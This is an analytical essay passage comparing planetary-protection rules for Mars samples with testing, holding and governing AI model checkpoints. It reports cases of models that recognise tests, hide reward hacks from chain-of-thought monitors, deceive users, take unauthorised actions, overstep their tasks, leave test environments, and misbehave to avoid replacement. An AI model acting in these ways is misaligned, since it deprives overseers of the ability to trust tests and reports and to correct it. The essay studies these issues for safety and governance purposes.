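After ten tests, almost all the remaining risk comes from the models that always pass, so staff, like the scientists with the Mars sample, would do better to switch to a different kind of test. One such test would reduce the chance to 0.11 percent if it detected half of the 720 hazardous models left after the first five tests, including half of those that recognise ordinary tests.

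The one-in-five figure is invented, and the real figure is hard to measure because the models in question are the ones the tests miss. The result also depends on the share of models that are hazardous before testing. If that share were 10 percent, a model that passed all five tests would still have about a 2.4 percent chance of being hazardous.

In a Mars sample, a blind spot shared by all the tests would be bad luck, because the organism's chemistry has nothing to do with the scientists' choice of instruments. With a model, the same skills that make it dangerous may also help it recognise tests. The developer can also enlarge the blind spot by accident. Suppose staff retrain each of the 2,480 hazardous models they catch in the example until it passes. In nine cases out of ten this removes the tendency to sabotage, but in the tenth it only teaches the model to behave well in tests. Another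 248 hazardous models then pass, and the chance that a model with a clean record is hazardous rises from 0.23 to 0.30 percent. Retraining has still removed most of the hazards, but a pass is now weaker evidence of safety.

### How training can spoil the evidence

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that damaged evidence in a similar way. Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks, to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

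*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more of Google's findings. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459.

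The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so these figures do not apply directly to Gemini 4 Argon. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

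Google's penalty resembles contamination of a Mars sample, because it happened before the test and changed what the test could show. But stray Earth microbes usually add a signal, which scientists can compare with their records of what was on the spacecraft. The penalty removed a signal, so if testers find no mention of shortcuts, they can't tell from the reasoning alone whether the model took none or learned not to mention them.

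Training can add false signals as well. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that early versions sometimes behaved as if they were in one of the company's published experiments on deceptive AI, because transcripts of those experiments had got into the training data. Testers who did not know about the transcripts could have mistaken this imitation for a tendency the model had developed by itself.

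Spacecraft engineers keep records of a spacecraft's materials and microbes. Developers could similarly log every reward and penalty, along with the output each one applied to, to help testers work out which evidence training might have altered. Developers could also keep some tests entirely out of training, much as Perseverance carries witness tubes that never collect rock. If a model did well on the tests used in training and badly on the others, staff would know that it had learned the tests.

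Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence even when developers are careful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. The company expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent, though it calls its two measures imperfect. Drawing on tests by the UK institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

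### Copies, repeats and earlier checkpoints

Every copy of a checkpoint is identical, so test results from one copy apply to the others, whereas scientists who test part of a rock sample must consider whether it resembles the rest. Testers can also train a copy to bring out a hidden ability and still have the original, but a gram of rock used in a destructive test is gone. However, a model may behave differently in different situations, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. They have no equivalent of an X-ray scan to show where trouble is most likely.

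Repeat trials reveal behaviour that a single trial would probably miss. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in the AISI test. At that rate, a single run would miss the behaviour about four times in five, and ten runs would miss it about 10 percent of the time. If a behaviour occurs only once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

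Repeating a test thousands of times is feasible for short tasks, but it may still not be enough. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 1 in 1,000. If staff then gave the model a million similar tasks, it could misbehave about 1,000 times. Repeating the test also doesn't help if the model recognises it every time.

Testers can also run the same test on a series of earlier checkpoints to find out roughly when a behaviour appeared, then look for the cause in that stretch of training. Google could see the effect of its penalty because it had results from the beginning of the run as well as the end. Scientists who suspect that a Mars rock has been contaminated can't make this kind of comparison, because they have no earlier copy of the rock.

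Old models and old test records remain useful when methods improve. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its written reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. Anthropic did not find its fourth security incident, from January 2026, until August, when staff were assembling old transcripts to share with METR. Scientists can also save samples for later study, though on a much smaller scale. NASA kept some Moon samples sealed for decades and opened one in 2022 to study with better instruments, but it can unseal each sample only once.

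### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can translate some of the intermediate numbers a model produces as it works into recognisable ideas. Anthropic used such tools in its tests of Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviewed each transcript from an automated behaviour test together with readouts of the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. cheema reports that 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

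Anthropic's figure is compatible with AISI's 96 percent because the two used different tests and counted different things. AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, while Anthropic counted cases in which this awareness seemed to influence what the model did. Anthropic's figure is more worrying in one respect, because it suggests that awareness often affected the result.

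The readouts have serious limits, however. They can connect awareness to a choice without showing whether the model would have behaved better or worse without that awareness. The scores depend on another AI model's judgement, and cheema finds the card's wording so confusing that the true extent of awareness is unclear. In AISI's exercise on sandbagging, methods that examined internal activity looked more promising than those that only observed behaviour, but neither kind was reliable. As of December 2026, researchers cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its decisions, so a readout that shows no sign of deception is only modest evidence of honesty.

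Even an unreliable readout can be more useful than another ordinary test if it helps developers catch some of the models that recognise tests. But developers should avoid rewarding a model for clean readouts during training, because it might learn to produce them without behaving any better, just as Google's model learned to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

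## Releasing, holding or discarding, and who decides

Tests will leave some doubt about any Mars sample or new checkpoint, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Space agencies agreed on most of the rules for that decision long before they had a Mars sample. AI developers have fewer fixed rules. In 2026 they released some dangerous models with safeguards, kept others in-house, and cancelled one shortly before its planned launch.

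### When a sample may leave containment

COSPAR makes testing for life and biohazards, or a proven sterilisation process, an "absolute precondition" for distributing any portion of an unsterilised sample. A laboratory therefore can't send out a chip of rock before meeting this condition, even if the chip looks like ordinary basalt.

The laboratory can treat portions of a sample differently, though. Staff could sterilise one slice with gamma rays and send it to a geologist who wants to date the rock, while the rest waits for testing. The geologist would lose very little, because gamma rays do not change the isotopes used for dating. The slice would be much less useful to a chemist looking for traces of life, because the rays break up organic molecules.

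If scientists detect something from another world that can replicate, the sample has to stay contained unless staff sterilise it. McDonnell and colleagues would stop the process earlier, holding the sample for review if its chemistry showed any evidence of life. The hold could end if the evidence came from Earth or from ancient remains. If it was recent and Martian, research would continue inside the laboratory.

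Agencies should settle this rule before the samples arrive, because the finding that triggers a hold would also make scientists everywhere want a piece of the rock. They also need to decide who can end the hold. The scientists who found the signal will understand it best, but they also have the most to gain from sharing it.

### Abandoning a sample in space

COSPAR's harshest rule applies before a sample reaches Earth. A mission should abandon a restricted sample if its containment "is thought to be compromised" and nobody can sterilise the sample. A mission should also abandon its sample if new evidence moves it from the unrestricted to the restricted class and its team can't ensure a safe return. If the spacecraft has already collected the material, it should not return to Earth or the Moon.

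The policy does not specify how strong the suspicion of a leak must be. Suppose, as before, that one container in 1,000 leaks and that a sensor gives a false alarm on one flight in 100. If the sensor catches every real leak, only about 9 percent of alarms are real. A team that abandoned its sample at every alarm would usually throw away a good one. If a second, equally good sensor gave false alarms independently of the first, about 91 percent of double alarms would be real. The second sensor might save a mission worth billions of dollars, so engineers should decide before launch which readings would make them give up the sample.

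These decisions also have a deadline. NASA's planned capsule had no engine, so nobody could have turned it away from Earth once the orbiter released it. An AI developer similarly can't take a model back once it has published the weights for anyone to download. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can still switch it off.

### Relaxing or tightening the class

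New evidence can move a mission into a stricter class at any time, but relaxing the rules takes longer. COSPAR's leadership must approve any change its panel recommends. The panel discussed the 2026 policy on icy worlds in London in April 2024 and in Cologne in April 2025, endorsed the text that October, and got approval in November. The new version does not apply to missions already on their way or in advanced development. This is reasonable for cleanliness rules, since nobody can clean a spacecraft after launch, but a team that learns of a new hazard while its spacecraft is returning may still have to abandon the sample.

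Evidence can justify tightening or relaxing the rules, but relaxing them takes more. Doubt is enough to keep a sample contained, whereas COSPAR wants scientific review, justification and consensus before anyone relaxes the rules for later crewed missions to Mars. In 1997 the US National Academies gave similar advice on robotic missions and added that an independent body should agree to any relaxation. An outside board also reviewed the evidence before NASA ended quarantine for Apollo crews. Clean samples from the dry surface of Jezero Crater would be weak grounds for relaxing the rules on a later mission that drilled into ice.

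### Who can authorise a return

COSPAR can advise a mission but cannot authorise or forbid it. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty gives that responsibility to states. Other governments can request consultations under Article IX if they fear harmful interference with their own space activities, but they have no veto, even though an escaped organism could spread to their countries. The 1972 Liability Convention makes a launching state pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground, regardless of fault. Lawyers could dispute whether an organism inside the capsule counts as part of the space object.

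In the United States, NASA authorises its own missions. Its planetary protection officer works in the agency's safety office rather than the science directorate that runs the missions. This gives the officer some independence, but both offices report to the same administrator.

Private companies need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring a spacecraft back to Earth. In September 2023 the FAA refused one to Varda Space Industries, whose capsule was in orbit carrying drug crystals made there. The capsule stayed up until February 2024, when Varda landed it in Utah after getting a licence. The case shows that a regulator can keep a finished product in orbit until its owner meets the safety requirements, although those requirements had nothing to do with alien life.

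A Mars sample would probably also need the president's approval. Presidential Directive 25, from December 1977, covers scientific experiments that might have major and lasting effects on the environment. The agency behind the experiment has to send an evaluation to the president's science adviser well in advance. The directive also covers experiments that people could reasonably be expected to call dangerous, even if the agency is confident that they are safe. In 2019 President Trump replaced the directive's rules on launching nuclear material but left its rules on experiments in place, so they probably still apply.

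However, NASA no longer has the quarantine power it had during Apollo. A regulation it adopted in 1969 let it quarantine any person, animal or object exposed to extraterrestrial material, but it repealed the regulation in 1991 because it had served its purpose. Federal health officials can still detain people to stop an infection from spreading, but only for diseases on a list set by the president, which does not include an unknown Martian infection. The president could add one quickly, but it would be better to draft the order before anyone opens a sample tube.

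### NASA's environmental statement for Mars samples

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, US agencies have to study and publish the likely environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. NASA began this process for the Perseverance samples in April 2022, published a draft statement that November and the final one in 2023. The statement compared landing the samples at a military range in Utah with not bringing them back. NASA concluded that the risk to the environment was not significant, because a release was unlikely and the samples were unlikely to contain anything harmful.

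Members of the public sent about 170 comments in the first round, and most opposed the plan, Leonard David reported in Scientific American. Many wanted scientists to test the samples off Earth. The International Committee Against Mars Sample Return, a small campaign group, had argued for years that any samples should first be examined in space.

The commenters were right that NASA's conclusion depended partly on an assumption about the samples that only testing could check. NASA could answer that the surface of Jezero Crater is cold, dry and heavily irradiated, and that the agency planned to contain the samples as though they were dangerous. The assumption therefore mattered only if containment failed.

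A more practical weakness was that NASA left its assessment of the laboratory to a second environmental impact statement. The public therefore had to comment on the landing without knowing where the samples would go next or who would work with them. Congress ended the programme's funding before NASA took up those questions.

Courts enforce the act, but the Supreme Court held in 1989 that it prohibits uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones. NASA had to publish its reasoning and respond to objections, but could then go ahead with its plan. Still, people could object to a specific plan several years before any sample could arrive.

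### Using or restricting a checkpoint

A developer that has tested a checkpoint can use it, restrict it, retrain it, shelve it or delete it. Unlike a Mars laboratory that has found a living organism, the developer may decide to use a checkpoint because the tests found a powerful ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards. Cybersecurity skill can also help defenders find flaws in their own systems, so a rule that required containing every capable model would lose most of the benefit. But the dangerous ability remains in the weights, and the public's safety depends on filters, monitoring and protection against theft.

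A developer can also restrict who uses a model. Anthropic revealed Mythos in April but held back all models of that class, partly because it considered them too dangerous to release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). In June it released Fable 5, a locked-down version of Mythos 5. Some companies give selected partners access first (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). This gives defenders a head start and lets the developer learn from a small group of users, though something can also go wrong at any of the partners.

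Companies use some models only internally. In August Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which its staff were already using heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by outsiders, but it does much less to reduce the danger that the model itself will act against instructions, because inside the company it can work on valuable code and perhaps on the next model. An AI analyst told Axios that if rivals slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would probably be first to reach artificial general intelligence. Keeping a model private can therefore give a company an advantage as well as cost it sales.

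### Retraining, shelving and deleting

Retraining is the usual answer to bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. Tests before deployment had missed these failures. OpenAI suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

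OpenAI found that improving the model's performance on the new tests also made it safer in real use. That is better evidence than a higher test score alone, since retraining can teach a model just to pass the tests. But the company had found the failures by letting staff use the model. OpenAI takes the episode as support for deploying models in stages. The episode could equally support longer tests before the first deployment, because a ten-minute test will not reveal a hazard that appears only after hours of work.

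If retraining fails or takes too long, the developer can shelve the model. The weights remain on its machines, where researchers can study them and a thief might steal them. If the chance of theft were 1 percent a year, the chance over ten years would be nearly 10 percent. The harm from a theft would usually shrink over that time, as other developers built models with the same abilities and defenders adapted. The developer can also reduce the risk by storing the weights offline in encrypted form and dividing the key among several people.

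Deleting every copy of the weights removes the risk of theft, if nobody has already stolen them. Engineers would have to find the backups and any nearby checkpoints that behave similarly. The company could still build a similar model from the training data and code, and any model trained on the deleted one's answers may have some of its abilities. Deletion also destroys evidence, since investigators can no longer run the model to find out why it misbehaved.

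In November 2025 Anthropic limited its own freedom to delete models. It promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to old models, and the possible interests of the models themselves. It also noted that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests to avoid replacement, and a promise of preservation might make such behavior less likely. The drawback is that the promise could cover a model that proves dangerous after months of internal use. It would not cover a checkpoint that never got past its first tests, so the decision to open a model to staff also affects whether the company can later destroy it.

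### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's release pause

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model would also go beyond its assigned task without checking back for further directions.

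OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). A model that works alone for longer has to make more decisions without asking, so the improvement OpenAI wanted may be hard to separate from the fault it found. The case is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a launch at a leading company, even at considerable commercial cost, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen next time, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result.

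Jain said that development should be safe inside the company as well as after release. Deciding not to sell a model does not by itself stop employees from using it. If the model was withheld because it deceives users, employees are exposed to that deception too, and they may give the model more access than any customer would.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had found the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause. The release pause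 is separate from the company's six-week delay in pretraining its next model and its 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research.

Better filters would not have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra, because the fault was in the model's behavior. But a well-behaved model may be safe for a company's staff and still unsafe to release if its filters let strangers use it to plan attacks. A developer therefore needs to decide separately on internal use and public release. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. Neither pause has a fixed length. That is sensible if clear test results end them, but outsiders can't tell how close the filters are to the standard unless Anthropic publishes that standard.

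### Who decides about a checkpoint

In most cases a company's executives decide. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient and informed the board. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the leadership. Under terms the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, a safety committee of its nonprofit board can also halt a release. The committee is more independent than the executives, but it is part of the organisation and relies on staff for the test results.

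California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to regulate internal use of the largest models. It requires big developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The plan has to cover how the company reviews risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight, before using a model extensively in-house. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months, and has to publish a report when it releases a new model. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, but the company chooses most of the standard it has to meet, and no official has to approve the model.

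The EU's AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market. Companies can show they comply by following a Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Signatories assess risks during development, and promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code therefore covers a checkpoint used internally if the company intends to sell the finished model in Europe. The act may not cover a model that never goes on sale, which was Anthropic's plan for Model 2. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and order them to restrict or recall a model.

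OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company fits such laws alongside its own rules. It covers models whose training computation meets legal thresholds. The older Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. An unusually capable model trained with little computation could therefore fall outside the legal rules but still be covered by the company's own.

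The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, encourages companies across the industry to let outside evaluators work inside them, much as Anthropic has, according to Amodei. The commitments are voluntary, and an evaluator who finds a serious fault can report it but has no legal power to stop a model.

The table shows when each of these measures applies.

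| Measure | Before or during internal use | At public release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company sets and runs its own tests | Executives approve; a board may intervene | The company can withdraw access |
| SB 53 | The company follows its published plan and sends the state summaries | The company publishes a report | Incident reports and fines |
| EU act and code | Risk assessment, if the model is meant for the EU market | The company reports to the EU's AI Office | Incident reports, fines, and orders to restrict or recall |
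| White House accord | Outside evaluators, by voluntary agreement | No approval required | No power to recall |

### The order that stopped Fable 5

The US government has already stopped a released model without a dedicated AI law. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received a national security directive that banned all foreign nationals, including those at Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. The company suspended access to both models. Anthropic said the government apparently believed it knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's restrictions.

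People close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies within the same department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch only days earlier (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

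A government that learns of a new danger after approving something should be able to reverse its decision, as COSPAR's rules allow for a mission in flight. The directive also reached internal use, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But nationality is a poor guide to who might misuse a model, and it has nothing to do with whether the model might misbehave. Export controls let officials act quickly, but there were no published criteria from which Anthropic could have learned beforehand what could trigger an order.

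### What Congress might change

According to Lotz, states have led AI regulation in the United States so far, and calls for new restrictions are growing. Congress could go further than California by requiring companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, or to accept outside evaluators on their premises.

Requiring approval before release would fill the largest gap in US law, but it would come too late for a hazard that appears during internal use. Evaluators inside the company could notice such a hazard much sooner. Their usefulness would depend on whether they could order a halt themselves or only alert someone who could.

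Amodei wants the law to require rigorous testing by government agencies or organisations they license, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wants it to block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is warranted. According to Lotz, Amodei told readers that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. His support makes such a law more likely to pass, but legislators should check whether thresholds proposed by a leading company would be harder for its rivals to meet than for the company itself.

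The political prospects have improved. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for his party's new majority.

### Independence, disclosure and the power to stop

NASA and an AI developer both have an interest in finding that their own project is safe. The developer's interest is stronger, because a delay may cost it customers, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. If holding a checkpoint costs the company c, and the company would bear only a share s of a harm of size H, the company gains from holding only when the probability of harm, p, is high enough that

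p × s × H > c

In the earlier example, a week's delay costs $5 million and the possible harm is $10 billion. Holding the model is worthwhile for society if the chance of harm is above 1 in 2,000. If the company would bear a tenth of the harm, its own threshold is 1 in 200. An honest executive who accepted the same evidence as everyone else could therefore still release a model that the public would want held. Liability would raise s, the company's share of the harm, and independent approval would take the decision away from the company.

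AI companies have begun to give outsiders internal access. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Such access helps assessors notice problems that a company's own staff have missed or grown used to. But OpenAI invited the assessors and can presumably end the pilot, so they are less independent than a regulator with a legal right of access.

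The public also learns about checkpoints much later than about samples. NASA published its draft statement years before the Mars samples were due. OpenAI confirmed GPT-6.1 Astra's failure only after a newspaper reported it, and SB 53 keeps the summaries of internal risk out of public records. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on a model's cyber skills could help attackers. A company could still say it is holding a model, which kind of test the model failed, and who will decide when the hold ends.

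A full environmental statement for each checkpoint would be impractical, since NASA's took about a year and OpenAI planned successive Astra models only weeks apart. A faster arrangement could follow NASA's "programmatic" approach, which assessed the general plan first and left details such as the laboratory for a later, narrower review. A developer could publish its general plan for new checkpoints once a year, including its tests and thresholds, and take comments on it. Each checkpoint would then need only a short review of whether it fitted the plan, which an outside body with the power to refuse could complete in days.

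## Where the comparison fails

Planetary protection deals with a hazard that is probably absent, that nobody made and that arrives in one sealed container. Missions are so rare that a delay of a few months for testing hardly matters. A new AI checkpoint differs on all these points. Some of the differences make quarantine more useful for checkpoints than for returned samples, while others make it less useful or more expensive.

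### Evidence from earlier samples and earlier models

Space agencies have brought back material from the Moon, several asteroids and a comet, and nobody has found alien life in any of it. The National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions* (2009) reports that scientists have found no organism in Earth's harshest environments that causes human disease or disrupts ecosystems. But some bacteria from hot springs on the seabed have evolutionary links to human pathogens, so the step from harmless to harmful may sometimes be small. The Academies judged the risk from Mars samples to be low but "not demonstrably zero".

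AI models have a more worrying record. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes cases in which models left their test environments and attacked outside systems. Testers have also directly measured dangerous abilities, such as breaking into simulated company networks. A developer should therefore expect its next flagship model to have such abilities, which makes quarantine more appropriate for checkpoints than for rock samples.

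This record also makes a clean result less reassuring. In the earlier example, five clean tests reduced a 1 percent chance of a hazard to 0.03 percent. If the chance starts at 50 percent, the same five results reduce it only to 3 percent. But the developer knows much better what to look for than a laboratory testing Mars samples does, so it can design more sensitive tests.

### A hazard that people build

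Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on how people build it, so it isn't a fixed chance like a roll of the dice. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, change what the training rewards, or stop the run. The risk from Mars samples is closer to fixed, because NASA can't change whether a rock in Jezero Crater has something alive in it.

Amodei runs an AI company and so has an interest in this view, but he is right that developers have choices a space agency lacks. A developer can prevent some hazards instead of containing them, so quarantine is less suitable as the main safeguard for a checkpoint. Developers still need quarantine as a backup because they don't fully control training. For example, Google's accidental penalty made a model less open about its shortcuts.

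A hazard's origin also affects how well it fits its surroundings. The biosafety expert Rocco Casagrande calls the ability to infect an organism like us "a highly evolved trait", and he does not expect Martian life to be dangerous on Earth (*Black swans from MARS?*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* (Fairén, Parro and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about Earth microbes on Mars by comparing them to tropical parrots. A dozen parrots from Asia would probably spread if released in Venezuela, but in Antarctica they would be dead within hours.

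A Martian microbe might do badly on Earth because it evolved under different conditions. A checkpoint is better suited to the environment it would enter, because it learned from human writing and computer code and would act among people and computers. In this respect, containment matters more for checkpoints.

### One rock and many copies

NASA has often lost track of its extraterrestrial samples. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that 517 had gone missing or been stolen by 2011, and that NASA eventually recovered a little over half. One piece of Moon rock, a gift to the governor of West Virginia, turned up in the home of a retired dentist. Once the authorities had that piece back, nobody else had it, whereas a stolen checkpoint could be copied before anyone recovered it.

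Recovering a stolen checkpoint doesn't help in the same way as recovering a stolen sample, because the thief may have copied the file. If investigators have a 50 percent chance of finding and deleting each copy, independently of the others, their chance of deleting all ten of ten copies is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

Like a stolen checkpoint that has been copied, a Martian organism that spread in the sea could not be recalled. But the organism would first have to survive and multiply in an unfamiliar place, while copying a file nearly always works. Running a large stolen model takes expensive computers, so a government might stop some copies from running even if it could not find them. Strong barriers still suit checkpoints better than samples, because a theft that can lead to more copies is harder to undo than a spill of Mars dust that staff can sterilise.

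### The argument from Mars meteorites

Asteroid impacts sometimes throw pieces of Mars into space, and a few eventually land on Earth. Robert Zubrin, an engineer who founded the Mars Society, argues that this makes quarantining Martian samples pointless. In 2000, he called the threat of back contamination "not only illusory but hallucinatory", according to the science blog Science 2.0.

Zubrin makes the argument more fully in *The Planetary Protection Racket*, published in Reason. He argues that the surface of Mars is sterile. It has no liquid water, and the Viking landers found no organic matter but did find soil chemicals that would destroy microbes. If microbes live there anyway, he says, they have already reached Earth. About 1,000 pounds of Martian rock land here each year, or some 3.6 trillion pounds over 3.6 billion years. Perhaps 10 percent of it left Mars with so little shock that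 bacteria inside could have survived. He compares quarantining a one-pound sample to building a "Maginot Line" while thousands of pounds arrive uninspected.

The claim about organic matter is out of date, since Perseverance has found some at Cheyava Falls. The meteorite argument is stronger, and the National Academies accept much of it. They estimate that perhaps five Martian rocks heavier than half a kilogram reach Earth each year, based on 210 meteorites that people saw fall between 1815 and 1960, three of them Martian. Atmospheric entry heats only the outer few millimetres of a meteorite. Even *E. coli*, which has little resistance to radiation, could survive about 6 million years of the natural radiation inside one.

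They reply that organisms would be more likely to survive the trip in a spacecraft. The Martian meteorites in today's collections spent between 350,000 and 16 million years in space, while a returned sample would spend less than a year there, inside a protective container.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because some rocks travel much faster. The Academies cite a model in which about 1 percent of the material thrown off Mars reaches Earth within 16,000 years and 0.01 percent within 100 years. At most one arriving rock in 100 would therefore have made the trip within a century. Applied to Zubrin's figures, the long-run average is

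1,000 pounds × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 pound a year

So up to about a pound of lightly shocked, fast-travelling rock would reach Earth in an average year, as much as the whole sample he describes. That is a thousandth of his headline figure, but it still adds up to a lot of rock over billions of years.

The National Research Council's *Mars Sample Return* (1997) makes a point that is harder to answer, which is that nobody has noticed any effect from Martian meteorites, but this does not mean there have been none. Microbes that invaded two billion years ago might have left no recognisable trace. Rocks that travelled quickly from Mars would also have arrived in bursts after large impacts, and no rock in the collections made the trip that quickly. The lack of observed effects in modern times is therefore evidence only about rocks that had spent hundreds of thousands of years in space.

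Nearly all known Martian meteorites are volcanic, probably because soft sediments break up when an impact throws them off the planet. Perseverance, by contrast, has deliberately collected mudstone from an ancient river system, where traces of life are more likely.

Zubrin's argument is therefore a good reason to lower the estimated risk, but not to drop containment. The planetary scientist John Wood, who led a National Research Council study of the question, accepted that Earth's survival so far was encouraging but was not confident enough to give up on a quarantine laboratory, according to Spaceflight Now's *Report recommends quarantine of Mars samples*. The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) similarly holds that agencies still need to be prudent with samples, even though meteorites make an absolute quarantine of Earth impossible.

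Fairén and colleagues want looser rules for spacecraft going to Mars, and they write that if Mars has microbes, those microbes have been arriving on Earth for billions of years. They would still keep the rules for samples coming back.

### When similar models are already in use

AI developers can make a parallel argument. If rivals already sell models that can do the same things, a malicious customer whom one company turns away can go to another, so holding back one more model protects nobody. What matters on this view is the added risk:

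added risk = chance of harm with the new model − chance of harm without it

Suppose the models already on sale create a 10 percent chance of a major cyberattack each year. Another model of the same ability might raise this to 10.5 percent, because a few more attackers would gain access to such a model. Holding it back would make very little difference. But if the new model could break into networks that none of the others could, it might raise the chance to 25 percent. In this invented example, the stronger model adds 30 times as much risk.

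The claim that the added risk is low therefore fails for a model stronger than any before it. For example, GPT-6 Astra could break into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into on every attempt.

A hold of a few weeks right after training would be useful even if, as a leading developer could reply, rivals will soon catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A new model poses the most added risk during those months, and the hold falls within them. Defenders could also use the time to prepare.

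A developer that is behind its rivals has a better case, but it must first show that its checkpoint is no stronger than theirs, which requires the tests that the hold exists to allow. The rivals' models also have filters and monitoring, which a new checkpoint may lack. The fairest comparison is with a model whose weights anyone can already download. If a checkpoint is no more capable than that, stealing it would give attackers very little.

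Even then, the argument covers only misuse. A model that deceives its users or sabotages their work is a hazard wherever it runs, and a rival's deceptive model has no access to this company's code. If five companies each use a model with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 5 percent. A sixth such model raises that chance to about 6 percent, adding almost as much risk as it would alone.

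The argument is also somewhat circular when every developer uses it. Each can cite the others' models as a reason to release its own, although together they created the risk that each treats as a given. No one can stop Martian meteorites from reaching Earth, but companies and governments can agree on a rule that covers every developer.

### Rare missions and constant checkpoints

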